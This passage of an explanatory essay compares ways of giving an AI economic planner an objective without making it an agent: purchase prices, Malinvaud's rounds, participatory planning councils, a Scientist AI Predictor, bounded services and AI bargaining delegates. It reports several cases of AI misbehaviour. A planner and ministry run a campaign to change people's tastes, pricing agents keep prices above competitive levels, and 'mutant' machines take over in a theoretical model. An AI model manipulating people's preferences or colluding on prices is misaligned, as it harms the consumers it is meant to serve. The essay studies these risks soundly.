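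A forecasting planner and an obedient ministry fit this description closely. Suppose the planner predicts how people will score each plan afterwards. It honestly forecasts a score of 7 for making the goods people ask for and 9 for a campaign to change their tastes. The ministry always carries out the plan with the highest forecast, so it runs the campaign. If the campaign stopped working, its forecast would fall and the ministry would switch plans. The planner only predicts and the ministry only obeys, but together they adapt to whether people's tastes can be changed.

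Scoring plans by people's present wants would prevent this, because the campaign would then score only 4. A ministry that could refuse to run any campaign would also prevent it. Making the planner more honest would not prevent it, because its output contained nothing false.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions that rule out anything more than trivial collective agency. Roughly, these are that each member follows a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes, and that the description of the group keeps all the information the group acts on. A planner that nobody updated and officials with a fixed rulebook could meet these conditions, but they would keep running the campaign after it stopped working, or ordering coats by an obsolete recipe. A planner and ministry that respond to changes do better, but responding to changes can also make them an agent.

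How a system's parts reach decisions also affects how much it resembles an agent. In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed what citizens wanted, then tried to predict the new results by treating each country as a single agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 89 per cent smaller than if the researchers had assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9 per cent larger. By this measure, a ministry that always follows the highest forecast is more like an agent than one whose decisions depend on which officials are present, though the second wouldn't necessarily be better at feeding people.

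Some philosophers would say that a ministry only acts "as if" it had intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes this view and the opposing one, that a corporation is an agent in its own right. Which view is right hardly matters for the people in the campaign example, because we can correctly predict what will happen to them by treating the planner and ministry as one agent.

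An existing government is also an agent in this loose sense, so adding a planner doesn't create an agent where there was none. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy can adopt AI in ways that increase its own agency, but doesn't necessarily do so. A change in how often officials disagree may be more worrying. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that liberal democracies depend on friction, including officials who argue with each other and talk back, and that too much efficiency might be incompatible with such democracies. Soviet officials frustrated the planners by keeping inefficient cement works open, but officials with the power to do that can also refuse to run a campaign.

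## Which arrangements could supply an objective without making the optimizer an agent?

An official who refuses to run a campaign that the optimizer recommends is also rejecting the objective behind the recommendation. Several planning proposals rely on such judgements from the start. They let shoppers, councils or other machines set the weights in the objective, so nobody has to write down billions of numbers.

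### Letting purchases set the weights

In McAllester's total automation economy, machines do all the manufacturing and management, and people only buy things. Each production process runs at some rate, using up some goods and making others. Whatever production doesn't use goes on sale at prices where people buy all of it. A plan passes McAllester's test if no small change possible with the available resources would raise its value at those prices.

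If shoppers pay 3 for bread and 4 for a coat, the plan of 60 bread and 20 coats passes. Let b and c be small changes in the output of bread and coats. The plan already uses all the labour and energy, so a change is possible only if b + 2c ≤ 0 and b + c ≤ 0. Multiplying these inequalities by the shadow prices, 1 and 2, and adding the results gives 3b + 4c ≤ 0, so no small change adds value.

Conversely, any plan that passes has shadow prices at which the processes in use break even and no idle process could make a profit. The same plan could therefore come from a central optimizer or from competing firms.

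Unlike written weights, shop prices change with the plan. Suppose the price of coats starts at 6 and falls by 0.1 for each coat on sale, so 20 coats sell at 4 each. A planner that takes current prices as given settles on 60 units of bread and 20 coats, worth 260. A planner that predicts how prices will respond can score higher by making coats scarce. It makes 65 units of bread and 15 coats, sells the coats at 4.5 each, and scores 262.5. People lose five coats that were worth about 21 to them and gain five units of bread worth 15.

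A planner that is better at forecasting can therefore serve people worse, as a monopolist does. McAllester's test avoids this by treating current prices as fixed. The same rule keeps the planner from advertising, because a campaign uses labour and paper but makes nothing that anyone buys, so at fixed prices it runs at a loss.

Purchases still leave large gaps in the objective, and they give more weight to what rich people want. If 100 people each have 10 to spend and one person has 1,000, that person has as much say over prices as the other hundred together. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, point out that a plan based on retail prices can be efficient whatever the distribution of money, so checking for efficiency won't reveal the problem. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. That would help,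 but a healthy person would then have the same say as one who needs expensive medicine. And since nobody earns a wage in a fully automated economy, somebody has to set incomes anyway.

Purchases also fail to show what public goods are worth. Suppose a street lamp costs 50 and is worth 1 to each of 100 households. Its total value is twice its cost, but no household will buy it alone, so the planner has no purchase to learn from. Albert and Hahnel describe a procedure that sets prices for private goods and quantities for public ones. People report how much a little more lighting would be worth to them, and the centre provides it if the total exceeds the extra cost. Households gain by understating that value if they must pay according to their answers, and by exaggerating it if they pay nothing.

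New goods also get too little weight. McAllester sets the price of any good not yet on sale to zero, and notes that offering such a good might improve the objective even though the plan passes the test. A planner could therefore pass the test every year without ever selling heaters, unless someone first put one on sale.

### When does a price become an agent?

McAllester ends by asking when the dual of an optimization problem, which finds its shadow prices, amounts to a set of agents. A story in *Economic Networks* (2022) suggests an answer. A queen's adviser needs to move iron from mines to blacksmiths as cheaply as possible, but her clerks are taking too long to find the best routes. The adviser asks a guild of traders to buy iron at the mines and sell it at the forges. On any route, the difference between the guild's buying and selling prices can't exceed her own cost of transporting the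 iron. Within that limit, the guild master looks for the prices that earn the guild the most.

The guild master's problem is the dual of hers. If the cheapest way to move all the iron costs 5, the guild can earn at most 5. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) gives the general result that the best bound from the dual equals the best value of the original problem, and that the bound is exact for every pairing the best plan uses.

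The guild master hires the adviser's old clerks to find his prices. So the same prices can come from traders who want money or from clerks who gain nothing from the answer. The dual is a set of agents only if whoever sets each price keeps the gain and can look for other ways to increase it. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, a clerk with a fixed formula isn't an agent, because the clerk would keep using it even if advertising became profitable, whereas a trader would start to advertise.

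The two versions of the automated economy are equivalent only while firms take prices as given. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review evidence that AI agents often don't do this. In repeated pricing games, independent agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is similar evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing became available in 2017. One explanation is that the agents experiment too little to discover that undercutting a rival is profitable. In one study, forcing them to experiment more moved prices back towards the competitive level.

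Hadfield and Koh also describe a bleaker model, by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply too readily. If the market can't reliably distinguish mutants from normal machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The model is only theoretical, but it shows how competing firms could stop serving shoppers even though shoppers' purchases were supposed to guide them.

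A planner that calculates shadow prices and sends orders to automated factories has execution but no inquiry or influence, as long as it takes shop prices as given. If competing AI firms find those prices instead, the firms may have all three.

### Plans agreed in rounds

A planner can also build its plan through a fixed exchange of messages. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud presented much of his procedure in 1960, at a planning meeting about what information the state and its enterprises should exchange, according to Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*. Kornai and Lipták's centre sends out quotas and receives prices, while Malinvaud's best-known procedure does the reverse:

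1. The centre announces a price for every good.
2. Each firm replies with the production plan that would earn it the most at those prices.
3. The centre adds the reply to its record of what that firm can do, and works out the best national plan from the record so far.
4. The centre calculates new prices from that plan and announces them.

Suppose the centre begins with last year's recipes for bread and coats. Its first plan is 60 bread and 20 coats, with labour priced at 1 and energy at 2. The coat makers know how to make a coat with 1.5 units of labour instead of 2. At the announced prices, that coat would cost 3.5 to make and sell for 4, so they report the method. The centre's new plan is 40 bread and 40 coats, worth 280 instead of 260, and the price of labour rises to 2 while the price of energy falls to 1. If nobody knows a method that would be profitable at the new prices, the exchange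 ends.

Under Malinvaud's assumptions, no round makes the plan worse, and with enough rounds the plan's score gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. One assumption is that large factories are no more efficient than small ones. However, the centre learns only about production. Malinvaud assumed "a utility function which is known by the central agency", so this version needs an adequate objective before it starts.

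In 1968 Malinvaud published a second model, which dealt with consumers. Each person receives a fixed share of the total value of all goods. The centre announces prices, people reply with what they would choose, and the centre raises the price of any good they request too much of. People don't have to describe their wants in full, but someone must first set the shares. Malinvaud called direct planning of individual consumption "meaningless in practice". Andreff adds that no planning system ever used either model, and that neither covers how to carry out the plan.

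Albert and Hahnel developed a more democratic version, participatory planning. In *Participatory Planning*, Hahnel (2021) describes how a board announces estimates of what each good and resource costs society. Neighbourhood councils then request goods to consume, and workers' councils propose what to make and which resources to use. The board adjusts its estimates much as Lange's board would adjust prices, and the councils revise their proposals until supply covers demand.

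Councils also need one another's approval, and the prices help them judge proposals. Suppose bread has a price of 3, labour 1 and energy 2. A bakery that asks for 10 units of labour and 10 of energy to bake 8 units of bread would use inputs worth 30 to make bread worth 24. Other councils would probably refuse, unless they thought the figures left something out. Only the bakers may then revise their proposal. Councils similarly check a neighbourhood's consumption requests against the effort its members have put into their work, as rated by their colleagues, plus allowances for need.

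The annual plan covers broad categories such as shoes, and producers settle sizes and colours during the year based on what people buy. Nobody has to vote on 12 billion lines, but the details depend on purchases again.

*Computer Simulations of Participatory Planning* tested how many rounds the councils would need. The simulated economy had 30,000 worker councils, 30,000 consumer councils and 600 kinds of goods, labour and natural resources. Each row below is an average of 40 runs.

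| Starting prices | Largest mismatch allowed for any item | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 5% | 11.85 |
| All the same | 3% | 19.2 |
| Last year's, after changes in techniques and tastes | 5% | 6.575 |

These figures are encouraging about the arithmetic, and *Pseudocode and Algorithms for Computer Simulations of Democratically Planned Economies* (Szczepanczyk, 2023) provides the algorithms so that others can repeat the tests. But every simulated council had a formula for its well-being, maximized it without error and reported honestly, and the consumer councils all had the same income. A real council of a thousand people would first have to agree on what it wanted, then reconsider six or seven times. Hahnel expects councils to do all this in December. The simulations can't show whether people would do it, and no government has yet run a trial with real councils.

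Councils could also try to steer the result. In *Strategic Behavior in Decentralized Planning Procedures*, Laroque and Champsaur (1982) study a procedure Malinvaud helped develop, with participants who consider how their current answers will affect later rounds. A council might likewise exaggerate its needs in the first round to appear to compromise in the second.

Participatory planning comes fairly close to ranking private goods as people would, given its rule for incomes. Its annual rounds let the ranking change, and no optimizer searches for extreme plans. The board only follows a formula, so the councils handle inquiry, influence and execution.

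### Forecasts without a goal

A planner could instead only predict the results of each plan and leave the ranking entirely to people. Scientist AI, the design by Bengio and colleagues, could make these predictions. Ministers would propose several plans, ask its Predictor about the likely results of each, and choose one.

The Predictor's training data records most sources as claims that somebody made, not as facts, which would be especially useful in planning. If a power station's manager reports a capacity of 70, the data records that report, and the Predictor estimates the true capacity separately. It might infer 80 from the station's fuel use and from how much other managers have understated their capacity. Managers who expected this could understate by more, but they would no longer mislead the planner just by sending in a false number.

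Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by their effects after release. Developers can use later observations only as data for a future training run. This rules out the kind of accidental selection that led shortsighted programs to influence people in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Some forecasts make themselves true, so accuracy alone can't settle which to publish. If a forecast of a sugar shortage would make people hoard sugar and empty the shops, while a forecast of plenty would keep the shelves full, both would be accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system with no freedom to choose its output because it must give the best estimate, but here there are two best estimates. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, the code around the Predictor, which must use explicit rules that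 people can audit. A rule that prefers the safer forecast works well for sugar. It can't decide between roads and tramlines for a town that would come to like either, so whoever writes the rules would have to decide which future tastes to encourage.

The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. *AI Safety* describes a deployment layer that permits an action only if its predicted consequences meet safety thresholds. For an economy, though, withholding the plan may itself be dangerous, because people still need food in the meantime.

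According to the safety argument, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they haven't measured either for a real system. The bound doesn't cover the scaffold's own safety, people misusing honest forecasts, or mistakes caused by poor data.

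LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). They will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Ordinary AI forecasters have become very good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. This is good evidence that machines can predict events with clear outcomes, but a forecast of whether a town will be glad of its tramlines in ten years can't be checked until then.

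Even a perfect Predictor would not supply an objective. If somebody writes that trams are better than roads, the training data records only that they said so. The Predictor can forecast how many others will agree, but people must still decide whether that number should settle the matter. Ministers could choose among ten plans using their own judgement in place of an objective, but they would probably miss many better plans. If software instead searches billions of plans for the one with the highest forecast, the planner and an obedient ministry can again act together as an agent.

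### Many small services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of AI services rather than as one mind with a goal. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as delivering a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. A government might order a forecast of next month's coat sales in Smolensk from one service, a timetable for coal trains from another and a household survey from a third.

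These limits remove some of a service's reasons to influence people. A service that finishes on Friday and gets no credit for later effects gains nothing from a campaign to change tastes that produces results only in its third year. The protection weakens if the ministry keeps reordering from whichever services leave people most satisfied, because that rewards later effects.

In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described services as doing "something that someone supposedly wants". Someone still has to specify what that is, and the specifications for different services may be incompatible. If one service made bread, another made coats, and each got half the labour and energy, they would score only 220, as the two sectors did in the first round of Kornai and Lipták's exchange. A coordinating service could divide the resources better, but it would need a measure of how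 much bread is worth a coat, which is the same problem the planner had.

Drexler's proposal also includes a service that creates new services. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update on the proposal, describes this service as drawing on strong models of what people approve of, and lists agents with particular tasks among the proposal's components. So the proposal still uses agents, but limits how long each agent works and what it works on. It could work well for survey design and small trials, since somebody can commission each survey or trial separately and read the result before ordering the next.

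Services that look separate may also depend on the same model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the original report for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. If the service that estimates demand and the service that checks the estimates both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. A ministry that compared their answers could then take their agreement as evidence that the estimates were right.

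### Delegates that bargain

Each person could instead have an AI delegate that learns what they want and buys, sells or bids for them. The central program would only match the bids, as the auctioneer does in Huang and colleagues' design. The delegates could save people most of the work of answering a planner's questions.

Hadfield and Koh warn that delegates will always represent people imperfectly, for the same reason that contracts are always incomplete. They distinguish two kinds of harm. A person may get the wrong goods at current prices, as a careless shopper would, or the delegates' mistakes may change prices so that they no longer reflect what people want. The second harm doesn't arise if the market is large enough that each consumer hardly affects prices, and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

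Averaging many delegates' estimates works much better when their errors are independent. Suppose a coat is worth 4 to everyone, and each of a million delegates estimates its value with an error that has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.002, so a planner that uses the average estimate as its weight will almost certainly choose the right plan. If the delegates instead run on similar models and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is about 1, and adding more delegates barely reduces it. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the average estimate falls below 3 about one time in six, in which case the planner stops making coats, and exceeds 6 about one time in forty-four, in which case it stops making bread.

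Averaging also doesn't help the person who gets the wrong coat. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang in which "AI clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they copy their owners with small errors. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Choosing a home or a job involves many more characteristics than choosing a loaf of bread.

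Delegates' mistakes don't always leave people worse off. In a model by Dai and Koh, systematic errors change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the errors. The model covers markets where sellers have some power over prices, so it may not apply to a planner that calculates prices.

Bargaining adds a problem that knowing more about what people want wouldn't solve. A person often gains from a delegate that cares less about reaching a deal than the person does. Suppose two people could share a gain of 10, and each tells their delegate to refuse anything below 6. Both delegates follow their instructions exactly, so there is no deal and neither person gains anything. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a possible race to the bottom.

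Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, is a small trial of such delegates. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the four versions of the market, while some participants in the other two had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model sold items at higher prices. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, people who had it also completed about two more deals each and paid $2.45 less per item as buyers, a large saving given that the average deal in the real market was worth only about $22.

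The trial shows that delegates can handle simple trades and that unequal delegates could distort an objective much as unequal incomes do. A basic income would not correct this distortion unless everyone also had an equally good delegate. The agents settled every deal themselves, but the owners could check the goods when they met to exchange them. That is easy to do with a snowboard, but not with a year's supply of electricity.

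The Cosmos Institute essay describes a proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute for larger intermediaries that would represent many consumers at once, judge whether a product had benefited them, and pay the supplier accordingly. A gym might then earn money when its members got fitter rather than when they forgot to cancel. This could correct prices that reward the wrong thing, and joining would be voluntary.

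The essay's objection is that the intermediary would have to turn people's idea of a good life into measurable criteria, and that few people would ever inspect the result. People could choose between competing intermediaries, but in the essay's view, picking a theory of one's own good is probably no easier than picking a product. The objection is strong for friendship or education and much weaker for a heater, which either works or doesn't. An intermediary that judged benefits by what people said afterwards could also score better by changing their standards.

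### Where the agency goes

Calculating shadow prices from shop purchases comes closest to planning without an agent, but only because the planner ignores how people respond to its plans. The other arrangements give part of the work to people or AI delegates who do respond. This may be an improvement if the work goes to a neighbourhood council, because inquiring and arguing are ordinary politics and the council's members have to live with the plan. Giving the same work to millions of AI delegates keeps the central optimizer just as simple, but it puts millions of artificial agents into the economy instead of one.

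The arrangements can also be combined. A planner could use people's purchases to decide how much bread and how many coats to make, and rely on councils to decide on street lamps. Buyers and councils could both consult a Predictor about the results. Each arrangement would need to cover only the goods it handles best, although somebody would have to decide how much labour and energy to leave for the lamps.

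| Arrangement | How adequate the objective is | Inquiry | Influence | Execution | What happens to agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Tracks tastes for goods on sale, but favours the rich and misses public and new goods; holds up best in small steps at current prices | Whoever puts new goods on sale | None if a program takes prices as given; otherwise firms | Automated factories | Mostly removed with calculated prices; moved to AI firms if they compete |
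| Rounds of messages | Malinvaud's first model assumes it; councils revise theirs every year, in broad categories | Councils and firms | Councils and firms, through their proposals | Councils; Malinvaud doesn't specify | Moved to people and institutions |
| Predictor | Has none; depends on the judgement of those who choose, and on how hard software searches | People who decide what data to collect | Whoever writes the rules for self-fulfilling forecasts | People, if they really decide | Moved to people and the scaffold |
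| Bounded services | Each covers one task; the coordinator still needs weights | Services that people commission | Limited, unless later effects decide who gets more work | Services, or people who use their results | Limited in time and scope; partly moved to the coordinator |
| Delegates and intermediaries | Can follow each person's wants, but shared errors and unequal delegates distort prices | Delegates | Delegates and intermediaries | Delegates | Moved to other machines |
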